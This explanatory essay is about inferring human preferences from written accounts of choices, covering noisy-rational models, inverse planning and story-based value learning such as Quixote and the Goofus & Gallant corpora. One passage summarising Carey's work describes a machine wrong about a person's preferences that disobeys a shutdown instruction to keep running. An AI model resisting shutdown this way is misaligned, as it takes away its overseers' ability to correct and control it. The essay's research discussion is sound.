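# Inferring human preferences from written accounts of choices, reactions and options not taken

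## What text could show about what people want

People write a great deal about what they did, what they could have done instead, and how they and others felt about it afterwards. These accounts appear in letters, novels, court reports and forum posts. Economists, psychologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers can treat them as evidence of human preferences, meaning what people want and what they would rather avoid. The hope is that a patient enough reader, human or machine, could infer these preferences from the accounts.

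In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that most of what people write about is "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it". He saw this as a reason for optimism, because machines would one day read everything the human race has written and find in it a massive amount of data about what people value.

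The half-joking line contains a useful distinction between what people do and what they think of it. Russell puts this more plainly in the slides for another talk, *AI: The Story So Far*, where he notes that there is vast evidence of human behaviour and of human attitudes towards that behaviour. A camera above a street would supply plenty of evidence of behaviour but very little of attitudes.

Russell took the idea further in a later podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. He said that people learn about other people partly by reading about the choices characters make in novels. Sometimes the author explains a character's motives, and sometimes the reader has to work them out. From such material a machine could build a "general prior about human preferences". In statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities one starts with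 before seeing evidence about the case in hand. The machine would then refine its prior for each individual. For example, it might learn that someone is a vegan and then that the same person voted for Donald Trump, and it would have to reconcile the two facts.

The proposal only requires books to be a better starting point than ignorance, not to settle what any particular person wants. They might be good enough for this even though, as Russell conceded in the talk, the evidence they contain is very biased.

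### A post about a job

Here is an invented forum post of the kind Russell had in mind:

> Last spring I turned down a job in another city. It paid 20,000 more than I make now, but I wanted to stay near my dad. My sister said I was throwing my life away. It's been a year and I still think about it.

The action is her turning down the job. The unchosen option is the job, along with the other city and the extra 20,000. Her sister gives a verdict, a bystander's judgement that someone acted rightly or wrongly. In the last sentence the woman reports a later feeling, but vaguely, since she doesn't say whether she is sorry.

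The sister barely counts as a bystander. If she had hoped to share the care of their father, or to escape it, her outburst is better described as a reaction, meaning a feeling or response from the person who acted or from someone the action affected. We can't tell from the post whether it was one.

The later feeling is ambiguous in another way. Russell (2019), in slides on how real people differ from tidy models, lists emotional states as something that both affects behaviour and reveals preferences. Guilt may have kept this woman at home, and her year of brooding may show how much the other job mattered to her.

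It seems clear that she would rather live near her father than have the job, though a reader has to infer even this. She never writes that she likes money, but a reader can be fairly sure that she does, because she mentions the 20,000 as something she gave up. The AI researcher Rohin Shah makes the general point in his summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible* that a listener has to consider that the speaker chose to say one thing and not another. His example is a request for a cup of coffee, which he would make only if he believed that somebody nearby sold coffee at a reasonable price. Likewise, someone who mentions the salary in a story about refusing a job expects her readers to find it attractive. So the post is evidence that she prefers more money to less, and that she prefers having her father nearby to having that much more money.

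### What counts as a preference

A preference is a person's ranking of one state of affairs above another, whether or not they act on it. Someone who would rather live by the sea than inland has that preference even if they have never had the money to move. Utility is a number assigned to an option so that preferred options get higher numbers.

Such numbers exist only if the rankings are consistent: a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Russell (2022) traces the history in *If We Succeed*. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli moved value from an external quantity, typically money, to an internal one that he named utility. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions, including the one about A, B and C, acts as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average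 utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This can be true of a person who has no such numbers in her head.

Momentary desires can also look like preferences in text. Russell's example in the talk is sneaking down in the middle of the night to take food from the fridge. He said a machine that watched him do this need not copy him; it could understand the motive and perhaps help him resist it. He used "human values" to mean whatever a person would prefer their life to be like, which covers much more than a craving.

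Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes immediate reward from utility more formally, using the example of a person in a garden. Smelling a rose brings a small immediate reward, though not for the hundredth time in a row, and pricking a finger on a thorn brings a small loss. The utility of being in the garden at that moment depends on everything still to come, so it differs greatly between someone about to get married and someone about to begin a long prison sentence.

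A person's preference can also differ from what is good for them, and this is common. The sister may be right that the other job would have given the woman a better life, and the woman may still prefer to stay.

Social norms are harder to separate out. A norm is a shared rule about what people ought to do, for example that grown children should look after their parents. Suppose the woman stayed only because her relatives would have thought badly of her for leaving. Then she preferred their good opinion to the money, which is not the preference her post seems to show. She would also choose differently if her relatives changed their minds.

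### Choices, statements and who asked for them

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose, from stated preferences, which people report when they say what they want.

Neither stated preferences nor behaviour can safely be taken at face value. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and Russell tells the story as a warning about machines that deliver exactly what someone asked for. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that people "cannot necessarily articulate those values and needs" which machines ought to serve. He therefore makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about preferences. But behaviour can also mislead. Russell points out that Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest Go players, didn't want to lose just because he made a move that lost him a game against a machine.

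Written accounts blur the distinction between revealed and stated preferences. The woman's refusal of the job is a revealed preference, and her explanation that she wanted to stay near her father is a stated one. But readers of the post didn't see her refuse the job, so they have only her word for both the choice and the reason.

Evidence about preferences also differs in why people produced it. Elicited data are choices or answers that people give because a researcher or company asked for them, such as responses to a survey about job offers or users' judgments of which of two chatbot answers is better. Naturally occurring text is what people wrote for their own purposes.

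Asking people has advantages. The person who designs a survey question knows what the options were because she wrote them. Russell makes the argument with a household example in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. A robot that silently watches its owner make coffee will learn something about how desirable coffee is, but it will learn faster if the owner explains the steps and shows it where the spare coffee is, and if it can ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

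The woman who turned down the job was not teaching anyone in this way, so she had no reason to say how large a salary would have changed her mind, and she didn't. But she had no researcher to please or questionnaire to get through, although she may well have wanted to look good to the people on the forum.

### A model of imperfect choosers

To get from a choice to a preference, a reader needs some assumption about how one leads to the other. The simplest is that people always choose what they prefer, and on that assumption Lee Sedol wanted to lose. A common replacement is the noisy-rational model, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always:

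P(c | C) = exp(b·u(c)) / Σ exp(b·u(a)), where the sum runs over every option a in C

C is the choice set, the options the person had or considered, and c is one of them. P(c | C) is the probability that the person picks c from that set. a stands for each option in turn, including c, and u(c) and u(a) are the utilities of c and a to the person. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, which gives every option a positive weight and better options larger ones. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter b, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the person chooses what she prefers.

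Suppose the woman's only options were staying near her father, with a utility of 1, and taking the job, with a utility of 0. If b is 0, her preferences don't affect her choice, and the probability that she stays is 50 per cent. That probability rises to 73 per cent if b is 1 and 95 per cent if b is 3.

So far the model has gone from preferences to choices. A reader of the post has to infer preferences from a choice, and Russell's prior from books would supply the starting probabilities. Suppose a machine estimates from its reading that 70 per cent of people in her position put the father ahead by one unit of utility, and the other 30 per cent put the job ahead by the same amount. With b at 1, the first group stays 73 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent. Once the machine reads that she stayed, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she puts her father first as (0.7 × 0.73) / (0.7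 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27), or about 86 per cent.

With b at 3, the same post would raise that probability to 98 per cent. The figure differs only because the calculation now assumes that people are better at choosing what they prefer, and that assumption did not come from the post.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a field Russell helped to found, is the study of how to infer what someone wants from what they do. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says people make such inferences all day. For example, when a man presses some buttons on a cash machine and takes the money, onlookers see at once that he is withdrawing cash. If he steps back and does it again, they start to wonder why. If they notice somebody filming him, they conclude that he is an actor.

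The noisy-rational model is a crude way to infer preferences because its errors are random, whereas a tired or frightened person may err in the same direction every time. Russell thinks that understanding Lee Sedol's losing move would take a very complicated model of human cognition, including its computational limits. Shah thinks such a model would be extremely hard to get completely right. The set of options, C, is also hard to specify, since many of the things a person could do never occur to her.

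### Why text attracts researchers

Text is an attractive source of evidence because there is so much of it. A corpus, a large collection of texts that researchers use as data, can now hold more accounts of people's choices than any team of interviewers could gather. In his 2017 TED talk, Russell described machines that could read with understanding as still to come. In 2022, he wrote in *If We Succeed* that language systems processed in a few days thousands of times more text than any human has ever read, but he criticized how well they understood it.

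Written accounts often describe choices with real stakes. For example, some people have to decide whether to take a well-paid job in another city if it means leaving their father behind, and some of them write about it. Few researchers could afford to offer thousands of people such a job to see who would take it. A survey can describe the same choice, but respondents don't give anything up when they answer.

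People also write about situations that a survey designer might never think to include. Russell mentions a passport official who takes bribes because he has to feed his family and send his children to school. Someone who saw only the bribery might conclude that he likes taking bribes, but a written account that includes the school fees supports the more useful inference that he wants to provide for his family.

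Russell's point about the official was that a machine could understand that he takes bribes to send his children to school, and help him do that without taking bribes itself. Whether a system can learn what people want is a separate question from whether it will help them get it. A confidence trickster, for example, is often an excellent judge of what other people want, and uses that knowledge to cheat them.

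In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell returns to the coffee example to separate knowing what a person wants from wanting it oneself. A robot that watches a person in the morning can learn that the person wants coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. He proposes that the robot's one fixed objective be to serve the person's preferences, which it learns from their behaviour. Whether anyone can build a machine that reliably has this objective is a separate question, and Shah expects problems there that better knowledge of preferences would not solve.

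Written accounts bear almost entirely on the first question, but the answer to it matters for the second. Shah summarises a paper by Ryan Carey on machines that are designed to serve a person's preferences but are wrong about what those preferences are. Such a machine may disobey an instruction to shut down because it mistakenly estimates that the person is better off if it keeps running.

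## Descriptions of actions, reported and invented

"She stole the bread" and "she took the bread" can describe the same physical movement. "Stole" also means that the bread belonged to someone else and that she had no permission to take it. It suggests a motive too, since people who can easily pay for bread rarely steal it. "Took" leaves open the possibility that the bread was hers or that she picked it up by mistake. A machine that learns from text has only the sentence, and the person who wrote it had already decided what kind of act this was.

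People who watch an action directly do something similar. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell said that he describes the man at the cash machine by his purpose rather than by how his arms and legs move. But a thief who had worked out a secret sequence of keys would look the same, and so would an actor, so the onlooker must be inferring the purpose, however quickly.

That inference shifts as the onlooker learns more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of every 1,000 men who press the buttons and take the money, 990 are customers, 5 are thieves and 5 are actors. An onlooker who has seen only this should be 99 per cent sure that the man is a customer. The man then steps back and does it all again. Russell's first thought is that the man may be trying to get round the limit on a single withdrawal. If 10 of the customers would do this, along with all the thieves and all the actors, the probability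 that he is a customer falls to 50 per cent. Then the onlooker notices a camera crew. If a crew always stands near an actor, but near a customer or a thief only one time in a thousand, the probability that he is acting rises to 99.7 per cent.

A written account can break off at any of these points. A witness who walked away before the crew came into view may honestly write that she saw a man robbing a cash machine. Her readers can't correct her, because she has given them her conclusion and left out the actions she based it on. If she had written that he pressed some keys, took the money, stepped back and did it again, they could at least have wondered whether it was a robbery. So plain descriptions are usually better evidence about the person who acted, and loaded ones about the narrator. "Stole" is a fair sign that the writer disapproves, or expects her readers to, while people describing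 their own thefts tend to write "borrowed".

### From a description to a goal

Planning finds actions that would achieve a goal, and inverse planning works backward from actions to the goal that would make them sensible. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that infers goals this way from a few sentences of English.

They tested it on an imaginary game show. A contestant, Alice, tries to reach one of three trophies (gold, silver or bronze) on an obstacle course, which in most versions has locked doors and keys. The text describes where things are, the rules and something Alice does, and the program has to work out which trophy she wants.

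The engine first uses a language model, a program trained to predict text, to translate each sentence into code. The model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, is given two or three examples of sentences paired with the right code, and the engine discards any translation that won't run. Sentences about the layout become constraints, and the engine generates a map that satisfies them. Sentences about the rules, such as which keys open which doors, become definitions of what each action requires and what it changes.

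Sentences about Alice herself are interpreted according to how much the narrator has summarised. A report that she walked three steps east is treated as a literal sequence of moves, while a report that she picked up two keys is treated as an intermediate goal that she could have reached by any steps.

The language model has then done its part, and the engine applies Bayes' rule to each trophy:

P(g | s, a) ∝ P(g | s) · P(a | g)

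Here g is a goal, s is the starting situation and a is the series of actions Alice took. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the engine rescales the results to add up to one. P(g | s) is the prior probability of the goal. The engine assumes that Alice is more likely to want a trophy that is easy to reach, so it makes this probability proportional to one divided by the length of the shortest route. P(a | g) comes from the noisy-rational model. The utility of a move is minus the length of the shortest route to the trophy that begins with that move, so Alice mostly heads straight for what she wants but occasionally strays.

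In one scenario the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver is three steps south and the bronze is five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. Her first three steps fit silver and bronze equally well, but the odds start at 5 to 3 in favour of silver because it is nearer to where she began. Her fourth step takes her past silver. Suppose, for illustration, that someone heading for bronze would take that step 70 per cent of the time and someone heading for silver only 10 per cent. The odds of silver against bronze become 5 × 0.1 to 3 × 0.7, so the probability of bronze is about 81 per cent. The people who took the test also favoured bronze. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when the researchers asked them directly, favoured silver, perhaps because it was closer.

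The whole test had 18 scenarios. Ying and colleagues recruited 46 people, who each read seven of them and rated every trophy from 1 (definitely not this one) to 7 (definitely this one). The engine's probabilities correlated at 0.927 with the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.658 for GPT-4 on its own and 0.100 for GPT-3.5.

The language models had particular trouble with an unfamiliar rule, that a key opens only doors of a different colour. When keys open only doors of their own colour, a contestant who picks up a red key is probably heading for whatever is behind the red door. Under the unfamiliar rule, the same description points to a trophy behind some other door. GPT-4's ratings under this rule had almost no correlation with people's, and GPT-3.5's were negatively correlated with them.

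Both models date from early 2023, and Ying and colleagues did not prompt them to reason step by step before answering. Language models have improved so much since then that we can infer little from the gap about how a 2026 model would do on the same questions. The experiment is still useful because it makes explicit what a reader needs to infer a goal from an action, including a list of possible goals and an assumption about how people pursue them. The reader has such a list for the game show, but not for the woman who turned down the job in another city.

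The scores also measure agreement with readers, not whether anyone was right about Alice, who doesn't exist. With a real person, all the readers of an account might agree on what she wanted and be wrong. The researchers also excluded six participants who had disagreed with the majority in at least five of their seven scenarios. This is a reasonable way to remove people who weren't paying attention, but it makes human judgement look more uniform than it is.

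### What a villain's choice shows

Most actions in novels, like Alice's, never happened, so they can't reveal preferences the way real choices do. For example, when a character in a detective story poisons her uncle for his money, we don't learn that real people want to do the same.

A fictional poisoner's motive is decent evidence of what people want. Writers need readers to follow the plot, so they give characters motives that readers will recognise, even if no reader would act on them. Villains usually want money, power or revenge, and when a poisoner kills for money, the writer doesn't have to explain why the poisoner wants it.

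If an author treats a fictional murder as an outrage and the detective as a hero, this suggests that the author disapproves of murder and expects readers to agree. Approval and disapproval are closer to social norms than to preferences, though, since people can admire courage in a novel and still prefer to stay at home.

In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, then both at Georgia Tech, put more weight on fiction than this. They start from the premise that programmers can't write out in full the values a machine would need, so the machine will have to learn them.

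Their second premise is that a culture's stories contain its values, mostly without stating them. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, says that protagonists enact the values of their culture, whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), he said that storytellers can hardly avoid giving their characters the values they cherish. The third premise is that a machine that understood enough of these stories could work out the values behind them. Riedl expects a machine that acts on those values to avoid harming people whenever it can.

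The first premise is hard to dispute. The second holds for many stories, but Riedl himself points out a serious problem with it. People who tell stories leave out whatever they expect their listeners to know. A newspaper report of a bank robbery contains the details that set it apart from other robberies, so a machine that read only such reports would never learn what bank robberies have in common. Stories also tend to center on something unexpected in an ordinary situation, so the reader may have to infer that the opposite normally happens. For example, a story about a waiter who throws soup at a customer is good evidence that waiters don't usually do that.

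By contrast, the blog TeleRead quotes a Stanford team who maintain that fictional lives are surprisingly accurate accounts of what real people do. Both views could be right, since a novel can have an unlikely plot and still show its characters doing everyday things, such as making tea, when real people would.

Riedl wrote in 2016 that the third premise would probably require human-level comprehension of narrative. Language models read far better now, so this looks like less of an obstacle. The final step, from knowing what people want to helping them get it, has not become easier in the same way. But Riedl also points out that stories can make characters' thoughts explicit, which a recording of behaviour can't.

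### From plot to reward

Riedl and Harrison's method begins by asking people on a crowdsourcing site to write simple stories about a given situation. Requesting stories is useful partly because someone asked to write about a bank robbery can stick to the typical parts, which a journalist would leave out.

A program then groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards sentences that fit nowhere. It arranges the events in a plot graph that shows which events must come before others (precedence) and which never occur in the same story (mutual exclusion). Next, it lays out every story the graph allows as a branching tree. A software agent, a program that chooses actions, then practises in a simulated world and earns a reward each time an action moves it along a branch. Through this trial and error, called reinforcement learning, the agent learns to collect as much reward as it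 can.

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tested the approach on an errand in which an agent had to bring medicine home from a pharmacy. The agent could see a doctor, withdraw money from the bank and buy the strong drugs it needed, or it could steal them. An agent rewarded only for getting the drugs would be inclined to steal, because that takes the fewest steps. Harrison and Riedl instead rewarded their agent for each new event in a story, with a reward equal to 10 multiplied by the share of stories in which the event occurs. An event in half the stories, for example, earned 5. The agent lost 1 for everything else.

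After 200,000 practice runs, the agent got a prescription, withdrew money and paid. If it failed twice to get a prescription, it bought weaker drugs that didn't need one and went home.

But Harrison and Riedl had drawn this plot graph by hand, and nobody stole anything in any of the 213 stories it allowed. The result shows that a reward built from honest stories can outweigh a dishonest shortcut, but not that a machine can discover honesty by reading.

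Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, used crowdsourced stories about a bank robbery in a system they named Quixote. The simulated bank has a robber called John, a teller called Sally, some police officers and 97 possible actions. Without stories to guide it, the agent found disappointing solutions. When it was rewarded for ending the scene, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When it was rewarded for John leaving with the money, he walked in, emptied the till and left without speaking to anyone. In the crowdsourced stories, John always interacts with Sally or the police.

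Quixote rewards the agent for following one of those plots. To do this, it has to match the events people wrote about to the actions available in the simulation, which it does by comparing their wording. Raising the similarity threshold for a match from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the number of usable plots from 2,936 to three.

According to Georgia Tech's account of the research, Quixote learns to act like the protagonist of a story rather than the antagonist. In this case the protagonist is robbing a bank. The reward follows what typically happens in a scene, which matches what people approve of only if someone has picked scenes in which people behave well. In both papers, Harrison and Riedl describe the target as "believable" behaviour, which seems the better description.

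Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, openly make a similar assumption, though they start from records of behaviour. They suppose that most people behave ethically most of the time, so they penalise an agent for doing things that people hardly ever do. In one test, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk and learns to go around the babies on the floor. However, the human records were simulated, and Wu and Lin programmed the simulated people to respect the babies 95 per cent of the time. The assumption may be reasonable for real pedestrians, but it would be a poor one for characters in crime novels.

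### Goofus and Gallant

A researcher would therefore like a set of stories in which the author's approval is easy to identify. One such set is *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that the American children's magazine *Highlights* has printed since the 1940s. It shows two boys facing the same everyday situation. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so a reader can tell whether the strip's makers approve of an action by which boy is doing it.

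Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, used the strip to train programs to recognise acceptable behaviour. They collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They labelled Gallant's actions "normative", meaning in line with what society expects, and Goofus's "non-normative". They then trained several programs on half the sentences and tested them on the other half. The best, a version of the language model BERT, gave the right label 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.4 per cent without that training.

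Twenty people who tried the same task scored 81.8 per cent. BERT's higher score is weak evidence that it understands good behaviour better than they do, because the researchers had told them to consider whether the behaviour was surprising, which is a slightly different question. BERT had also been trained on almost 700 examples of what this strip counts as good.

Frazier and colleagues then tested the trained programs on other kinds of story, including ready-made plot events from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers. For example, forging a friend's signature to escape debts is non-normative, while trying to clear a friend accused of a crime is normative. BERT labelled 74.1 per cent of the *Plotto* events correctly with no further training.

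That result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labelling and about 0 for guessing, even if one label is much more common than the other. BERT's coefficient was 0.338. Another program, which did get extra training on *Plotto*, had an accuracy of 74.8 per cent and a coefficient of 0.103, so always choosing the more common label would probably score about as well. On summaries of science fiction stories, the best program had an accuracy of 73.1 per cent and a coefficient of 0.427, which is weak but real evidence of transfer. With extra training on each new source, BERT reached 83.8 per cent on *Plotto* and 87.4 per cent on the science fiction.

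The test events were also easier than average. Five people had labelled each one, and the researchers discarded 345 of 900 events from *Plotto* and 355 of 800 from the science fiction because the labellers disagreed too much. Some of those were no doubt just badly written, but others must have been cases where it is hard to say whether someone behaved well, which a machine that has to act can't avoid.

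Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, published the 1,387 texts and 819 of the pictures. BERT now reached 94.05 per cent, but it had more sentences to learn from than in 2019, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the 2019 one. A more informative comparison is with an off-the-shelf program that detects whether a text's tone is positive or negative. It scored 62.46 per cent, which suggests that BERT was doing more than separating nice words from nasty ones.

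It still had trouble with sentences such as one in which a boy tells his father he is sorry and thinks he has broken his camera. The boy gets only one label, although breaking the camera is bad and admitting it is good.

A label of this kind also doesn't include a reason. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) tried to identify the principle at stake in each strip, such as patience, politeness or cleanliness. They asked crowd workers to name the principle in their own words and sorted the answers into 13 groups, which left 772 labelled comics. A program that used only the text picked the right principle 32.3 per cent of the time and included it in its top three guesses 52.9 per cent of the time. A new group of people did worse, at 13.9 and 36.9 per cent.

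The people saw only 13 strips, one for each principle, so a few oddly chosen strips could have lowered their scores. None of the 25 people who looked at the cleanliness strip chose cleanliness first, probably because of a problem with the strip. But the principles do overlap. A boy who helps his sister tidy up might be showing cooperation, helpfulness or friendliness, and the "right" answer is only what some earlier crowd workers wrote.

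The 2025 corpus had the same problem. When three people chose principles for the same strip from a fixed list, their agreement was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Al Nahian and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, choose two principles for each strip, and asked people to check its choices. In a sample of 100, the checkers accepted at least one of the two principles 93 per cent of the time and both 61 per cent. People can agree to a reasonable suggestion more easily than they can come up with the same answer independently, so I wouldn't take this as a sign that the disagreement had gone away.

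People seem to agree more readily that Goofus has done wrong than about which rule he has broken. The strip also contains evidence of what children prefer, though its makers may not have intended this. In one panel, Gallant studies before he watches television. This shows that the adults behind the strip want children to study first. It also shows that children would rather watch television, since otherwise the lesson would be unnecessary. Goofus does as he likes, so his behavior may be better evidence of what children want than Gallant's.

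### Stories that are harder to read

*Goofus & Gallant* always makes clear who is in the right, but many authors leave their readers in doubt. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift's narrator argues calmly, with figures, that the poor of Ireland should sell their babies as food. A program that took the narrator's views for Swift's would get Swift's values backwards. A language model will probably recognise this satire because critics have been explaining it for almost three hundred years, but a recent sarcastic forum post has no such commentary to help the model interpret it.

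Narrators can also be wrong about themselves. Stevens, the butler who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, explains his life in terms of duty and professional dignity. Most readers conclude that he loved the housekeeper and let her go. A program that recorded his stated reasons as his preferences would miss this. Readers can recognize Stevens's mistake because they know people who talk like him, so the novel is some evidence that real people misdescribe what they want in this way. People writing forum posts may make the same mistake, but without a novelist's clues to help readers notice it.

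Tragedy causes trouble for any program that judges an action by its outcome. Sophocles' Antigone buries her brother against the king's orders and dies for it. Her death is terrible, but it doesn't show that the burial was wrong in the way Goofus's misdeeds are. Many readers admire her because she knew the penalty. Breaking the law isn't a reliable sign of the author's disapproval either. In *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's children. Victor Hugo calls it a theft but directs most of his anger at the society that punishes him.

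A competent reader can handle all of these by asking what the author thinks of the characters, but that doesn't help when the author's own values are the problem. Frazier and colleagues removed racist and misogynistic plot events from *Plotto*, which cut the number of events from 1,462 to 900. They also left out every *Goofus & Gallant* strip from before 1995, because the manners the strip teaches have changed a good deal since the 1940s.

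Both decisions seem sensible, but the researchers could make them only because they already had views about which values to keep. The discarded material is still evidence of what its authors expected their first readers to accept. A machine that read the old strips alongside the recent ones, with the dates attached, could learn which rules had changed, but somebody would still have to tell it which ones to follow.

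## Options that were not taken

To learn anything from a person's choice, a reader has to know what else the person could have done and how good those alternatives were. The woman who turned down a job in another city stayed where she was, as did millions of other people that year. Most of them had no offer to refuse, so their staying isn't evidence that they were devoted to their fathers.

The noisy-rational model shows how much a reader can learn from the woman's decision to stay when she could have gone. Suppose the reader thinks she is equally likely to put family first or money first. If she puts family first, staying has a utility of 2 and going has a utility of 1. If she puts money first, these utilities are reversed. With b at 1, a family-first woman stays with probability 0.73 and a money-first woman with probability 0.27. Learning that she stayed therefore raises the probability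 that she puts family first from 50 per cent to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 73 per cent.

Now suppose that the other job was poor, so that going has a utility of 0 on either hypothesis. A family-first woman stays with probability 0.88, but a money-first woman also stays with probability 0.73, because a bad salary gives her little reason to move. The probability that she puts family first is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.73), or about 55 per cent, so the reader has learned almost nothing from the same choice.

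The extra 20,000 in her post determines which calculation applies. If she had written only that she turned down "a job", and good and poor jobs were equally common, the answer would be about 62 per cent.

People seem to reason like this without doing the arithmetic. *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning* gives the example of a friend who goes to see a comedy. How strongly this suggests that he likes comedies in general depends partly on what else was playing. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked people to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser preferred a particular item. The predictions of a model that worked backwards from choices to preferences agreed with the rankings. But the participants were shown the alternatives, and making this inference is a different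 task when you have to guess them from a few sentences.

### Available, considered and mentioned

The options available to the woman, the ones she considered while deciding, and the ones she mentioned in her post may differ. For instance, her new employer might have let her do the job from home. If that never occurred to her, we can't infer from her refusal what she thinks of working from home.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the problem with a shopper buying peanuts. The shop stocks a cheap pack with extra peanuts in dull packaging and an expensive pack in flashy packaging. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes he compared the two will conclude that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

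So C, the choice set in the noisy-rational formula, should contain the options the person considered. Economists also have difficulty identifying these options. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) distinguishes the feasible options from the smaller set a person actually chooses from, and points out that the standard way of estimating preferences assumes the researcher can observe the smaller set. Economists have found ways to relax this assumption, but their methods have other requirements. The method in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) needs each person to choose repeatedly from the same unobserved set, whereas someone who describes a choice in a forum post has usually made it only once.

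Text has an advantage here because writers often name an alternative, and their wording hints at what kind it was. "Turned down" implies an offer, so the option was available and the writer at least knew about it. "Almost" usually means that the writer considered the option seriously. "Instead of" is weaker evidence that the option was available, because a man who writes that he spent his twenties working instead of seeing the world may never have had the money to travel.

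The phrases "if only" and "what if" need the most care. *Counterfactual Thought* (Byrne, 2016) associates them with imagining a different past. Suppose the woman had added, "If only I'd asked to work from home." She may have thought of this months after she refused the job. If so, a program that added it to her choice set would wrongly record that she had considered and rejected working from home, when she wishes she had thought of it.

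### Near misses

The alternatives people mention are not a random sample of the ones they had. Kahneman and Miller (1986) proposed in *Norm Theory* that people compare an event with alternatives it brings to mind, which they construct from memories of similar experiences or by imagining how things could have gone differently. On this account, people find it easier to imagine a normal alternative to an unusual event than an unusual alternative to a normal one. A driver who crashes on an unfamiliar short cut will think of his usual route. He is unlikely to think of having sold his car, though that would also have prevented the crash.

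Later evidence supports at least part of this. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) replicated, in two preregistered studies with 684 participants in total, the finding that people associate more regret with a bad outcome when it follows from unusual behaviour. According to *The Psychology of Counterfactual Thinking* (2009), people typically start thinking about alternatives in response to negative or unusual events. A writer is therefore likely to mention options that a small change would have brought about, and to do so when something went wrong.

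A near miss is evidence about a person's preferences only if that person made the decision. If the woman had written that she almost got the job, the decision would have been the employer's. If she had written that she almost took it, the reader would learn that she valued staying and going about equally. That would suggest that having her father nearby was worth a little more to her than the extra 20,000 and whatever else the other city had to offer. If she had refused without a second thought, the reader could not estimate the value as closely, since it might be 20,000 or ten times that.

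However, a program that treated these close decisions as typical would infer that people find every choice difficult. People also have much stronger preferences, which rarely lead to near misses. For example, almost everyone would rather not sell their father's house without his knowledge, but few people report that they nearly did.

### Options that never occur to anyone

Russell's *Human Compatible* raises a more general objection to inferring preferences from behaviour, which Rohin Shah illustrates with his own example. People are nearly always carrying out a plan that is part of a larger plan, and most of the things they could do never occur to them. While Shah was writing his summary of the book, he wasn't considering whether to become a fireman, and he hadn't calculated that writing would best satisfy his preferences. He was writing because the summary was part of a newsletter, which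 was part of other plans. An observer who assumed that he had compared the two careers would draw a false conclusion about how he feels about being a fireman.

The objection is very strong against a machine that watches people at arbitrary moments, but it seems weaker against written accounts, since people tend to write about the moments when a plan is in doubt. A job offer forces the woman to compare two lives she wouldn't otherwise have compared. She also says she wanted to stay near her father, which tells readers which larger plan the decision served.

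Someone who has never thought of leaving her home town won't write about choosing to stay. She may be content, or she may not know anyone who has left, and we can't tell which from the absence of a post.

People's preferences also affect the options they get. Job offers from other cities rarely come without an application, so the woman had probably applied. Someone certain about staying near her father wouldn't have applied, and would have had no offer to turn down. So people who write about refusing such jobs are likely to be more tempted by them than people who never got an offer.

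Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, show how badly choices can mislead when people with different preferences are offered different options. In their example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog one time in four, and the rest are dog people, who choose a dog three times in four. Nobody's choice between a cat and a dog depends on whether fish are for sale. But cat people are usually offered only a cat and a dog, while dog people are usually offered a fish as well.

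If "usually" means three times in four, cat people and dog people are equally common among those who can't have a fish, and half choose a dog. Among those who can have a fish, dog people outnumber cat people by nine to one, and 70 per cent choose a dog. Anyone looking only at the choices would conclude that having the option of a fish makes people want a dog.

Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real data. In hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, price looks more important to users than it is, because the site shows many of them hotels that already suit them and they then pick the cheapest. The researchers could correct for this by giving some bookings more weight, using what the data recorded about the users and their searches. This correction would be hard to make for a forum post, because the writer seldom explains how she came to have her options.

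### Choices that don't look like choices

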